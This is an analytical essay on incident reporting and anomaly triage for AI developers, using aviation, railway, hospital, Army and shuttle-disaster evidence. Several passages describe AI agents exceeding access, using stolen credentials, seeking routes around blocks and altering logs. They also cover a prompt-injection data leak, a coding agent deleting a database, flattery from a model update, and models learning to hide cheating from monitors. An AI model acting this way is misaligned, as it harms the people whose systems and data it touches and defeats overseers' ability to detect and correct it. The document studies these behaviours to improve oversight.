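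That difference is small, and the grouping is unreliable. Sherratt and Dainty sorted the companies by reading their websites, which cannot show what happened on the building sites. Neucom believes that three of the four deaths were at Laing O'Rourke, a builder with an official zero policy that its own safety chief dismissed, and would move that firm to the other group. That would leave one death in the zero-policy group and three in the other, reversing the original result. Neucom favours zero policies and is not impartial, but a finding that reverses when one company is reclassified is weak evidence.

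The study also measured accidents, which are the wrong outcome for judging the effect on reporting because deaths and serious injuries are the hardest events to hide. In their later *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles*, Sherratt and Dainty argued that the benefits of zero policies lack empirical support, and urged caution until it is clear that the policies do not harm accident reporting. The effect on reporting is therefore still an open question.

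Records can also become false because a standard is impossible to meet, as happened in the US Army. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) described an institution that encourages and sanctions much of its members' dishonesty. Wong and Gerras taught at the Army War College and drew their evidence from discussion groups with officers. *Army's paradox*, an account of the work by their colleague Allen, explains that officers face so many requirements that they falsify training certificates, personnel evaluations and battlefield reports, to the point where senior leaders do not trust the Army's own assessments. An earlier War College study had counted 297 days of mandatory annual training to fit into 256 available days, so commanders could not comply, and the form gave them no way to report that.

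Discussion groups cannot show how common the practice is, and officers complaining about paperwork together may encourage one another to exaggerate. But the gap between 297 and 256 does not depend on anyone's candour. In the model of the man and his sandbox, the man had one failure to confess, whereas an officer who signs for training that never took place does so every year, along with everyone around him, and after a while he probably stops regarding it as a lie. Wong and Gerras note that the Army readily passes down requirements whether or not units can comply with them all, and that it had hardly discussed how its culture adapts.

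Companies can also spoil a reporting system they set up with good intentions. *Problems with safety observation reporting*, a case study of a construction site where workers handed in observations about hazards, concluded that the scheme had eroded trust between the workforce and management and could do more harm than good. The study covers only one site, but it is a reason not to assume that adding a reporting form is harmless.

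### Hospital units with more errors on record

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson's study of eight units in two hospitals, found more recorded medication errors in units whose staff rated their nurse managers highly. Investigators looked for errors by reviewing patients' charts and asking staff to report them, and staff answered a questionnaire about their unit's leadership and working relationships. Edmondson, a researcher on teams, had expected well-led units to make fewer errors.

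Edmondson suspected that these units were more willing to talk about mistakes. A research assistant who did not know the error rates or the survey results then observed the units and interviewed their staff. His impressions of each unit's openness correlated strongly with its number of recorded errors. Nurses in some units spoke of errors as a normal thing to discuss, while nurses in others expected to be treated as if they were on trial.

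In the notation used earlier, Edmondson's investigators measured *r* × *n*, and she inferred that *r* explained the differences. The blind interviews make that plausible, but there were only eight units, and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them. Perhaps busier units with sicker patients made more mistakes and also attracted better managers. The study is a strong caution against reading a low count as good news, but it only suggests that kind managers bring out reports. Three of the four studies that GAO's review found on safety culture and reporting also linked a good culture with more reports, although most of those samples were not random either.

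### What aviation protects

Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes used to risk prosecution, and newspapers could obtain the reports under freedom-of-information law. Parliament changed the law in 2001. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 15 reports in the year before the new reporting system and 980 in the system's first year, according to *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*, by Naviair's Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg.

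The 65-fold increase in a year is too large to be explained by controllers becoming more careless, so most of it must come from events that they would previously have kept to themselves or had no reason to write down. That makes the Danish count more convincing than most comparisons without a control group. Only a small minority of the new reports concerned a loss of separation, where two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, so the increase does not mean that Danish controllers had been hiding 965 dangerous events a year.

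The law also did more than remove punishment. It made reporting compulsory and penalised controllers who failed to report. It protected those who reported within 72 hours, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, or negligence due to alcohol or drugs. It kept reports confidential and made leaking them an offence. Naviair explained the scheme to its controllers and told them what it had learned from their reports. In the incentive model, Denmark lowered *F*, raised *C* and probably raised *b* at the same time, so the 980 reports can't be attributed to immunity alone.

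The older American system separates the people who receive reports from the people who can punish. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about the approach. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975 but soon decided that people would report more freely to another organisation. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn.

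The immunity the FAA offers pilots who report to NASA is narrower than its reputation suggests. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, provided the FAA has not found that pilot in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate acts, crimes, accidents or a lack of qualification, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names included. The FAA promises not to use the report itself against the pilot, but it can act on evidence from other sources, such as radar.

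As in the incentive model, pilots have the most reason to file when they suspect that somebody has already noticed. The collection therefore offers many accounts of incidents but is a poor measure of how often they happen, and NASA warns users against treating the number of reports as a frequency. It also lacks a clean before-and-after comparison. It does show fairly well that a regulator can keep its power to punish and still receive a steady flow of admissions, if it promises limited leniency and does not handle the reports itself.

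The FAA also has at least eight separate voluntary programmes, for pilots, dispatchers, technicians, flight attendants and others, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). The paper also cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's records. Most of these reports come through one main channel, but at least ten others contribute. A bird in an engine leaves evidence and is nobody's fault, which may help explain the high reporting rate.

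### Where just culture draws the line

Safety specialists call the principle behind these systems "just culture". RSSB describes it as an atmosphere of trust in which people are encouraged to give safety information but know where acceptable behaviour ends. It protects honest slips and reasonable decisions that turned out badly, but not sabotage or recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk). A common test, from the psychologist James Reason, is whether another person with the same training would have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the individual will not prevent the next occurrence.

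Suppose the man who configured the sandbox left out a firewall rule because two settings had almost identical names. Under a just culture, he reports the mistake and the company renames the settings. If he switched the firewall off because it slowed his tests, knowing that agents were running, reporting it does not protect him. Most real cases fall between these two. For example, everyone on his team may have switched it off on busy days, and their manager knew. Reason's test would clear him because his colleagues did the same, so the test can excuse a bad habit if it is widespread. The responsibility then moves up to the manager who allowed it.

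Some versions of the objection that protection weakens accountability are stronger than others. The economic version, that people who expect no penalty take less care, has some support from Guerrero and Innes's pollution study. But the aviation systems offer only limited protection. A careless pilot still risks crashing or being caught, and gets no waiver of the penalty for a second violation within five years.

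A harder objection is that confidentiality keeps information from the people whom mistakes hurt. When Denmark closed the reports to newspapers, passengers lost a way to find out about dangerous mistakes, and they had not agreed to the arrangement. A defender can reply that there were only 15 reports to read under the old law. That reply is good only where the organisation would not have learned of the mistakes without protecting the people who reported them. It also does not explain why outsiders shouldn't at least see the findings with the names removed, as NASA publishes them.

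An investigator who already knows that an error killed someone will find it easier to call the error reckless. People deciding whether to report have to guess how that investigator will judge them, so a vague exception for gross negligence can frighten careful people as well as reckless ones. Time limits and named exclusions are cruder, but an engineer can check them before writing a report.

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine American safety-critical industries and found that few systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two aims tend to require opposite designs. They suggest separate systems, with a voluntary one to collect lessons and another to support audits and penalties. This seems the best reply to the objection. A company can hold people to account through inspections and its own investigations without using what they volunteered. But it will sometimes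 know about a culpable act only from the person's own report, and it must then leave that act unpunished.

### What carries over to AI developers

Together, these studies make it very likely that people who expect blame leave out a large share of what goes wrong, and fairly likely that credible protection brings much of it back. It is unclear how much of the improvement protection causes, because the organisations that introduced it usually also simplified the rules or began replying to people who reported. The studies provide almost no evidence on whether more reports made anyone safer. Naviair's data, for example, are counts of reports. Showing a safety benefit would require tracing particular reports to particular repairs and then showing that the accidents stopped, which is difficult in aviation because serious accidents are rare.

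The railway evidence probably applies best to how people classify incidents. AI developers might think they are protected from underreporting because their systems log much of what an agent does. But Network Rail also had most of its minor injuries in a database, and the problem was which category people chose for them. Similarly, a log will record that an agent connected to another team's server, but somebody still has to decide whether that was an escape.

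Confidentiality protects reporters less at a frontier AI developer than in aviation, because few people work on any one system. An analyst can hide one pilot among many thousands by deleting a name and a flight number, but if only four people have access to a sandbox, their manager will know who reported a problem with it whatever details are deleted. A great deal therefore depends on how that manager behaves. The closest parallel here is Edmondson's hospital units, which were small teams under one boss, though there were only eight of them.

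Job mobility could make AI engineers either more or less willing to report. An engineer with offers from other companies has less to fear from losing overtime than a track worker on a temporary contract, so the crude threats that RSSB heard about should frighten her less. But the field is small enough for a reputation to follow her, and if she plans to leave in six months, she may not bother with a report that will bring benefits only after she has gone. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

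Underreporting started earlier and went further among Network Rail's building contractors than among its own staff. AI developers buy testing and data work from contractors, and a contractor who hopes for a renewal is in much the same position. A developer that is lenient with employees who report incidents but judges its suppliers by their incident counts should expect the suppliers to underreport.

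The Army's experience applies wherever a developer asks staff to certify before a release that they have completed a long list of safety checks. If the checks take three weeks and the schedule allows two, the developer can find the shortfall before anyone has to sign by adding up the time the checks take.

The Danish multiple is a poor guide to what AI developers should expect, because controllers there started from almost no reports. Reporting has less room to grow at a developer whose engineers already talk fairly freely in chat channels. It might even be easier there than in any of these industries, because a pilot or a nurse usually has to report something she did herself, while an engineer is often reporting something an agent did. That advantage disappears if the company treats the agent's behaviour as the engineer's failure.

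## How does anomaly triage work, step by step?

Triage begins when staff record an anomaly without judging its cause. They then reproduce or corroborate it, classify it, estimate its harm and cost, and compare how often it happened with how often it could have happened. Somebody assigns an owner and a deadline, and the owner closes the record with evidence. Later, a reviewer checks the closed records for patterns.

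Companies vary the order and detail of the steps because no standard prescribes them. IEEE's standard on anomalies, IEEE 1044-2009, supplies much of the vocabulary but leaves the process to each organisation, including who assigns the ratings and how to settle disagreements about them. IEEE no longer maintains the standard. It made it "Inactive-Reserved", a status for standards not revised within ten years, on 5 March 2020 and lists no project to replace it. Sidhu and colleagues treat whether AI companies should standardise triage at all as an open problem.

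### Writing the record

The person who notices the anomaly should write it down immediately, before anyone has explained it. In *The Bug Life Cycle*, an article in the defence-software journal CrossTalk (2003), the testers Lisa Anderson and Brenda Francis recommend impersonal wording and one bug per report, because people tend to deal with the first problem in a report and forget the rest. IEEE's attributes fit the advice about impersonal wording. They include the names of whoever observed the failure, opened the record, investigated and closed it, and the activity in which the defect arose (design or coding, say), but they have no field for the person who introduced it.

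The reporter won't know everything, and readers may later mistake a guess for a fact. Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents and similarly marks a field as missing wherever the source does not settle it.

For an ordinary bug, the software version and the steps that trigger it may be enough. An agent's behaviour unfolds over many steps, and the record has to cover them. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to list what it should contain:

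- the messages between the agent and its user or other agents, and the agent's written reasoning
- the data it read and changed
- the tools it could use, and those it did use
- the freedom its designers gave it, and the freedom it exercised
- whose identity and permissions it acted under, and who or what gave it the task

The pairs are the useful part. In the engineer's case, the designers meant the agent to reach one download server, but it reached two machines. The list is a proposal, and nobody has tested whether it helps investigators. It is mainly for attacks on agents, though Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that the description of the agent could also be used for incidents an agent causes.

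*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* adds the exact model version and the settings that control its randomness. It also gives an example of a failure whose cause couldn't be established without internal logs. In 2025, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data. Nobody could tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a genuine request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway, and these two faults may need different fixes.

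Such logs contain personal and commercial information, so companies delete them after a while. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025. If a company applied that default to its own tests, a triager who reached the record in week five might find the logs already deleted. Whoever opens the record should therefore first stop the relevant logs from being deleted.

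### Reproducing or corroborating it

In Anderson and Francis's process, a verifier follows the reporter's steps and sends the report back if the bug does not appear. This check works badly for agents, because the same agent can act differently on the same task. If an agent does something odd in 6 of every 10,000 runs, a verifier would need about 5,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again. Restoring the original task, model version and random seed should improve the odds, but a web page may have changed since then, or another agent may no longer be running.

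Corroboration usually takes less effort. The engineer can check whether the results server logged a connection at the same time as the sandbox did. The second log is more useful if the agent could not write to it, since Pustozerova and colleagues warn that agents may manipulate logs if somebody has programmed or compromised them to do so.

One of IEEE's sample values for closing a defect report, "Not found", covers both a failure that nobody could reproduce and behaviour that turned out to be intended. An AI developer should distinguish these cases, because it can close a record when the behaviour was intended, but not merely because nobody could reproduce a corroborated event.

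### Classifying it

IEEE requires an organisation to record a value for each of its attributes but leaves the choice of values open. The engineer's missing firewall rule might get these, mostly from IEEE's samples:

| Attribute | Meaning | Value for the missing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The worst effect the defect could have or did have | Major |
| Priority | Its place in the queue relative to other defects | High |
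| Probability | The chance that it will cause failures again | High (above 70%) |
| Effect | The kind of requirement it affects | Security |
| Mode | Whether something is wrong, missing or superfluous | Missing |
| Disposition | How the record ended | Corrected, after a test |

Severity covers what a defect could have done as well as what it did. The agent only listed files, but the same gap would have let it delete them, so the rating is "major". Kumar and colleagues record realised and possible harm in separate fields, which seems even better. They count a coding agent's reported deletion of a live database at the software company Replit as realised harm, but they count the Copilot leak as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

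Under IEEE's approach, the organisation responsible for the software judges severity from its own perspective. In the sandbox case, the owners of the results server might judge the severity differently, and they should have a say.

IEEE's sample scale for probability is too coarse for rare disasters. "Low" means anything under 40%, so a defect with a one-in-three chance of causing another failure gets the same rating as one with a one-in-a-million chance. AI developers should replace it with a finer scale, as any company is free to do.

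The agent's decision to look around another team's server is harder to classify than the firewall rule, because it may not come from a faulty line of code. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts causes into three groups. System factors include training and the code around the model. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent had. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, though the term doesn't imply that it thinks as a person does. All three can apply at once. The missing rule gave the agent access it did not need, the agent chose to use that access, and its training may have rewarded finishing tasks by any route. A triager who stops at the firewall rule has found one cause and a fix for it, but may miss others that could lead to later incidents.

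### Estimating the cost and counting the events

Suppose agents at a frontier developer touched a forbidden resource, such as a file of passwords, 12 times in 40,000 runs last month and 30 times in 50,000 runs this month. The triager estimates that investigating each event costs $200 in staff time and that the worst plausible outcome is a $20 million loss.

The count has risen two and a half times, but the agents also ran more often. The rate has doubled, from 3 to 6 per 10,000 runs. At the old rate, the company would have expected 15 events this month:

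50,000 × 3/10,000 = 15

Chance alone moves such counts around. When events are rare and independent of one another, the standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, is about the square root of the expected count, here 3.9. A common rule in quality control is to investigate anything more than three standard deviations above the expected count:

15 + 3 × √15 ≈ 27

Thirty events exceed the limit, so the triager escalates. But the limit is calculated as if the old rate were known exactly, when it was estimated from only 12 events last month. If the true rate were exactly 3 per 10,000, 30 or more events would occur in about one month in 2,400. If the rate was unknown but the same in both months, a split of the 42 events at least this uneven would occur about one time in 40. That is still rare enough to justify spending an afternoon on the logs. A baseline of six months or a year would make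 the limit more reliable, provided the agents had not changed during that time.

A developer can do this calculation because it knows how many times its agents ran. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading their catalogue of public cases as a failure rate, since nobody knows how many runs produced those cases. An automatic monitor can help count events. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes one at OpenAI that checks the agents' sessions after they end and sends suspicious cases to people for review.

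Costing the 30 events begins easily, with $6,000 of staff time. The expected loss depends on how often such an event leads to the $20 million disaster:

| Chance that one event causes the loss | Expected loss from 30 events |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $6,000 |

The problem deserves several engineers for a month in the top row, but in the bottom row it costs no more than the staff time already spent on it. The decision depends on a probability that nobody has measured, and the company's own records are not enough to determine it. Having 42 events without a disaster rules out only chances above about 7% per event. To rule out a chance of 1 in 1,000 with similar confidence, the company would need about 3,000 harmless events, which would take more than eight years at 30 a month.

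The calculation is still useful if the triager starts with the cost of a repair and works out how likely a disaster must be to justify it. A $50,000 repair, for example, pays for itself within a month if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 12,000 per event. Colleagues can then discuss whether anyone is confident that the chance is lower, and why. This is more useful than arguing about whether the expected loss is $6,000 or $600,000, because nobody has to invent a number.

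### What must escalate regardless

Multiplying severity by frequency has a known weakness, which is that a rare but severe problem can rank no higher than a frequent, minor one. Anderson and Francis rate severity from 1 (the computer crashes or hangs) to 5 (a suggested enhancement) and likelihood from 1 (always) to 5 (never), and fix the bugs with the lowest product first. Under this scheme, a crash that happens rarely (1 × 4) gets the same score as an inconvenience that happens every time (4 × 1). That tie may be reasonable for a printing program, since a user can restart the computer, but it would be absurd if the rare event were an agent copying passwords to an outside server.

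Google's *Embracing Risk*, a guide to running large online services, compares two faults in a contacts app. One occasionally stops profile pictures from loading, and the other shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers investigate the second fault, which no number of missing pictures would justify.

Severe events should therefore go to someone senior, however rare they are and however small the estimated loss. Disasters are too rare to supply data, so the estimate is least reliable where the possible loss is largest. New kinds of events should also go to someone senior, because the company has no rate for them and can only guess at the loss. Such events are common with AI. Sheahan (2026) writes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, on OpenAI's alignment blog, that some failures are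 discovered only once models are exposed to the full range of real use, despite extensive testing.

The rule works only if people agree on its terms beforehand, because after an event someone will always have a reason to think it wasn't severe. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists triggers for a formal written review, including "Data loss of any kind", which an engineer can apply without asking anyone. A developer might write similar triggers for an agent that reaches a system outside the company, uses a credential nobody gave it, or alters a log. "Novel" could mean that no closed record describes the same behaviour by the same route.

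One objection is that everything an agent does is slightly new, so senior staff will get too many escalations and stop reading them. Sidhu and colleagues describe the burden that a high volume of alerts already places on the people who check them. The company can limit the work by requiring only that a named senior person read the record within a day and write down a decision. After the first few cases of a kind, the behaviour is no longer novel. If the volume is still too high, the company should add readers or openly narrow the triggers, because otherwise tired triagers will narrow them in private.

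### Owners, deadlines and closure

After someone ranks a record, it needs a named owner. Anderson and Francis keep the developer's name on a bug even while testers have it, so that it returns to the same developer's list if the repair fails. IEEE's attributes include the dates when a failure was observed and when its record was opened and closed, but no deadline for action. A company has to add that field and decide what happens when the deadline passes. The safest default is to escalate overdue records automatically to the next level.

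A deadline should reflect how much damage could accumulate before it passes. At 30 events a month, a two-week deadline allows about 14 more. That may be acceptable if each event costs $200. If a single event could cost $20 million, the owner should block access to the resource today and find the cause later.

The person who set up the faulty system may well be responsible for repairing it, since he knows it best, but he shouldn't also rate the fault. Anderson and Francis suggest, as one possible rule, that a product can ship once no bug scores 10 or less. In their scheme, losing a function that has a workaround rates 3 for severity. If that happens "sometimes", the score is 9 and the bug blocks the release. If somebody changes "sometimes" to "rarely", the score rises to 12 and the product can ship. The rule sets a target of zero for bugs scoring 10 or less, which gives people a reason to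 raise those scores. Anderson and Francis reduce this risk by having the reporter assign the ratings and sending disputes to a committee.

IEEE defines a "closed" record as one on which nobody plans further action, "regardless of whether the defect has been removed". One of its sample outcomes for a failure is "Cause unknown", for cases where the symptoms stopped. Both labels are accurate, but a manager may assume that closed records have been fixed, so the owner should have to attach evidence. For the firewall rule, that could be a test showing that the sandbox now refuses the connection. For an agent's behaviour, the owner can run the original tasks again under the new safeguards, as OpenAI did after one of its models misbehaved in internal use. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. A result like that supports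 closing the record with a note of what the safeguards still miss.

### Reviewing closed records

A triager sees one record at a time, so they can handle each one sensibly and still miss what the records have in common. Suppose the company closes the gap that let an agent reach the results server in March. In April an agent gets past a different restriction with an old password, and in May another persuades a colleague's agent to fetch a file for it. Each record has a different owner and describes a different defect, and each defect was repaired well. Only someone who reads all three is likely to notice that the agents look for another way in when they are blocked.

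In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi compares repeatedly patching the latest issue to sitting on a time bomb. Sometimes a patch is all that a problem needs, and a reviewer can find patterns in noise. But Pustozerova and colleagues describe incidents in which every component works as expected and the fault lies in how the components interact. The owner of a single component would have trouble finding these faults.

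The reviewer should look hardest at duplicates, unknown causes, and low-priority records postponed more than once, because these outcomes required the least work. A hundred reports marked "duplicate" of a record whose problem nobody has fixed are a reason to raise that record's priority. Google has added fields to its template for written reviews so that software can search the reviews for common themes across products. This helps if everyone who fills in the fields understands them the same way.

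### Error budgets

Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* describes two software practices that explicitly reject a zero target. One is the error budget, an agreed amount of failure that a service may have in a given period. If the target is 99.9% availability, the service may be down for 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in 30 days.

While some of the budget remains, developers may release new features. When they have used it up, they stop releases and work on making the service more reliable. Google often counts failed requests instead of minutes. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99% can fail 250 of them.

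In *Service Levels and Error Budgets*, the Google engineers Jones and Murphy say that 100% is "almost never the right reliability target". Past a certain point, users stop noticing the improvement because their phones and networks fail more often than the service does. The next step in reliability may also cost 100 times as much as the last. In Google's example of a service that earns $1 million, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in another $900, so the work is worth doing only if it costs less than that.

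An error budget also changes the incentive to conceal failures. In the earlier model of the man and his sandbox, *F*, the penalty for a failure, stays small until the budget is nearly gone, then jumps because the next failure would stop everybody's launch. If developers had to report their own outages, they would then have much the same incentive to conceal them as a team with a zero-incidents target. Google avoids this by measuring failures with its monitoring system, so nobody can protect the budget by keeping quiet.

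An AI developer could sensibly set a budget for agents that time out or call a tool incorrectly, because software can count those events and each does little harm. A budget for forbidden access would be a mistake. Google's $900 figure is based on the assumption that every request has the same value, and the damage from downtime is limited by how long it lasts. The damage from one agent with a stolen password has no such limit. Staff would also infer from a budget of 50 forbidden accesses a month that the first 49 were acceptable.

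### Blameless postmortems

The other practice is the blameless postmortem, a written account of an incident, its effects, its causes and the steps that should prevent another. The writer assumes that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. The writer then explains why that information was wrong or incomplete, since that may be fixable. Senior engineers check whether the draft goes deep enough into the causes, and the team shares it as widely as is useful. Google's reason for avoiding blame is that people who expect punishment will not report problems.

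At a company meeting in 2014, a Google engineer described how a release of his had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he reversed it. Colleagues gave him two small bonuses, and an audience that included the company's founders applauded. His story probably encouraged others to speak, but he was easy to applaud because he had reversed the release immediately. A better test of the culture would be how colleagues respond to an engineer who took six hours to notice a problem. Google says it has fewer outages thanks to this practice, but it gives no figures, and it was changing many other things at the same time.

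With AI agents, the charitable assumption should cover only the people involved. An investigator can reasonably assume that the engineer who configured the sandbox meant well, but she needs to find out whether the agent was pursuing something it shouldn't have been. She also can't interview the agent as she would a colleague. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* warns that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its decision.

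### Where AI agents differ from web services

The control limit of 27 assumed the events were independent. Agents often run from the same instructions, so one bad sentence in a task description can cause many events. Suppose forbidden accesses come in batches of five because each faulty description goes out to five runs. The company would then expect three batches a month instead of 15 separate events. The limit would rise to about eight batches, or 41 events, so 30 events would no longer exceed it. Kumar and colleagues had the same problem in their catalogue. They put the share of events with real harm at 24%, with a range of 20% to 29% if every record is independent. When they allowed for records from the same website, the range widened to 15% to 38%.

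IEEE handles shared causes by counting failures and defects separately. In its example, Sue and Joe each find that the password box is missing from a login screen, which makes two failures and one defect. A triager can likewise count events and causes separately for agents. The count of causes will be provisional, and Sidhu and colleagues list whether repeats are one incident or many as one of the field's unsolved problems.

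Web services change too, but a new model can behave differently everywhere at once. Suppose the developer replaced its model during the second month. The old version made 20,000 runs with 6 events, and the new one made 30,000 runs with 24. The old version's rate is still 3 per 10,000, while the new one's is 8. The combined monthly rate of 6 describes neither version, and a triager who trusts it will look for something that got gradually worse. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore advises logging every change to the model and the code around it. Even with such a log, the cause can be hard to find. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and later said that several changes that had looked beneficial individually might have caused the problem in combination.

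Unlike a failed request to a web service, an undetected anomaly in training can make the next one more likely. If agents that read the password file finish more tasks, and the developer trains them on finished tasks, each undetected event reinforces the behaviour. The count then rises because nobody acted on the earlier events, so an estimate that assumes a constant rate will be too low.

Penalising the behaviour in training can lead models to hide it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites a finding by Baker and colleagues that models penalised for reasoning about how to cheat can learn to conceal what they are doing. After such training, the developer's count of forbidden accesses might fall from 30 to 3, either because the agents make fewer of them or because they have found a route that the detector does not cover. To tell which has happened, the developer needs at least one detector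 whose results it never uses in training, such as the access log on the machine that holds the passwords.

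## Can neutral names and cost estimates make a serious warning look acceptable?

The advice to write "anomaly" on the form goes back to IEEE 1044-1993, the earlier edition of IEEE's standard on classifying software anomalies. IEEE preferred the word to "error", "defect", "bug" and seven others "because it conveys a more neutral connotation". *Defect Prevention and Removal*, RIT's slides for a software engineering course, reproduces the sentence from the standard.

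IEEE was describing how the word sounds, not whether people report more when a form uses it. A fair test of that would give differently worded forms to two similar groups of staff. RSSB's railway inquiry, Edmondson's hospital study and the Danish aviation reform did not do this, so their results are not evidence that a neutral word increases reporting. RIT warns students that developers may suppress defect data to look good, but its remedy is to never use such measurements to evaluate people. The idea that a neutral name brings in more reports is plausible but still a guess.

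A neutral word may also lose its neutral meaning. In interviews for *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), a study of how companies monitor running software, eight practitioners used "anomaly" as a synonym for "failure" or "error". One defined it as any catastrophic failure. Under that definition, the engineer's stray connection would not warrant a record.

The definition in *anomaly*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency NIST, has a more serious weakness. A condition counts as an anomaly if it deviates from the specification or from "someone's perceptions or experiences", but experiences change. By the tenth time an agent accesses the results server, the event no longer surprises anyone, so staff who go by experience will stop seeing it as an anomaly even though the specification still forbids it.

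### Burned O-rings

Something like this happened twice in the American space shuttle programme. Each of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters was built in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint and Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the damage back to the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, though the designers expected no gas to touch it. No recovered booster ever had worse damage to a main O-ring in that type of joint. Yet the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, gave the problem no tracking number, and nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight. Proper anomaly triage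 would have prevented this first mistake.

In February 1984 two more O-rings were damaged on one flight. This time the contractor, Morton Thiokol, filed a problem report titled "Slight char condition on primary O-ring seal", and Marshall tracked it. According to an entry of 8 March, Thiokol reasoned that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of the ring, and that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test. The entry ends, "Therefore, this is not a constraint to future launches."

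With that entry, a recorded anomaly became an accepted one. The phrase "slight char" is soothing, but the numbers did more to make the damage seem acceptable. The safety margin was the five thousandths of an inch between an estimate and a laboratory result, for a part that wasn't supposed to lose any material. People who accepted those numbers could stop asking why gas was reaching the seal and ask only how much of the seal it would burn.

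Some people at NASA did object. A Marshall engineer wrote in late February that Thiokol's plans to solve the problem were "very weak", and in April headquarters asked for a formal review. The final answer came nine flights later, in August 1985.

A frightening label did not help much either. In December 1982, Marshall conceded that the second O-ring might not work as a backup and moved the joint into "Criticality 1", the category for parts whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle and its crew. NASA's rules required a backup, so managers signed a waiver in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. Several of them told the Rogers Commission they had still expected the second ring to work in all but the worst cases. Some tracking documents kept the old, milder rating long afterwards.

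The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. According to the summary of her argument in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), people at NASA gradually redefined anomalous behaviour as normal, and poor communication between layers of the organisation, which she called "structural secrecy", made the problem worse. According to an extract in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan initially investigated whether the Challenger launch involved misconduct, using rule violations as her test. She concluded that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, including the one for waivers.

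Vaughan is more charitable to NASA than the Rogers Commission, which found that the agency had minimized the joint problems in briefings and reports. Both may be right about different people. But if Vaughan is even partly right, protecting people who report problems from blame is not enough, because the people who accepted the damage were not hiding it.

### When "anomaly" was the alarming word

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell from Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and struck the wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven crew members. NASA's original requirements had ruled out dangerous debris from the tank, but foam had been falling off since the first flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces NASA's paperwork on the foam, in which the term "anomaly" had almost the opposite effect from the one IEEE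 intended.

At NASA, an "In-Flight Anomaly" came with a duty. Before the next launch, a named part of the organisation had to solve the problem or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. Foam losses from one fitting, the bipod ramp, received this label whenever anyone noticed them, and staff then found ways to close the records:

- In 1983 they closed one because technicians had repaired the shuttle's damaged tiles. The paperwork for the next flight did not mention correcting the foam.
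- In 1992 one office closed its record of a foam loss as an "accepted flight risk", which means a real danger that NASA tolerates. Another office closed a record of the same loss as "not considered a flight or safety issue".
- In 1993 staff closed records of foam from nearby parts of the tank partly because the debris was "in-family", or within NASA's experience.

Then in October 2002 the ramp lost a piece of foam about a foot long. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly. The programme's managers instead gave the tank office an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to fly on 10 November. They later moved the deadline to after Columbia's return. Because an "action" did not have to be discussed at the next readiness review, the documents for Columbia's review contain no discussion of the foam loss.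 Managers did classify the foam loss during Columbia's own launch as an In-Flight Anomaly.

So the harm came from a choice between two neutral terms, only one of which required someone to act before the next launch. An AI developer that sets strict requirements for handling "incidents" and loose ones for "anomalies" can expect many events to be classified as anomalies.

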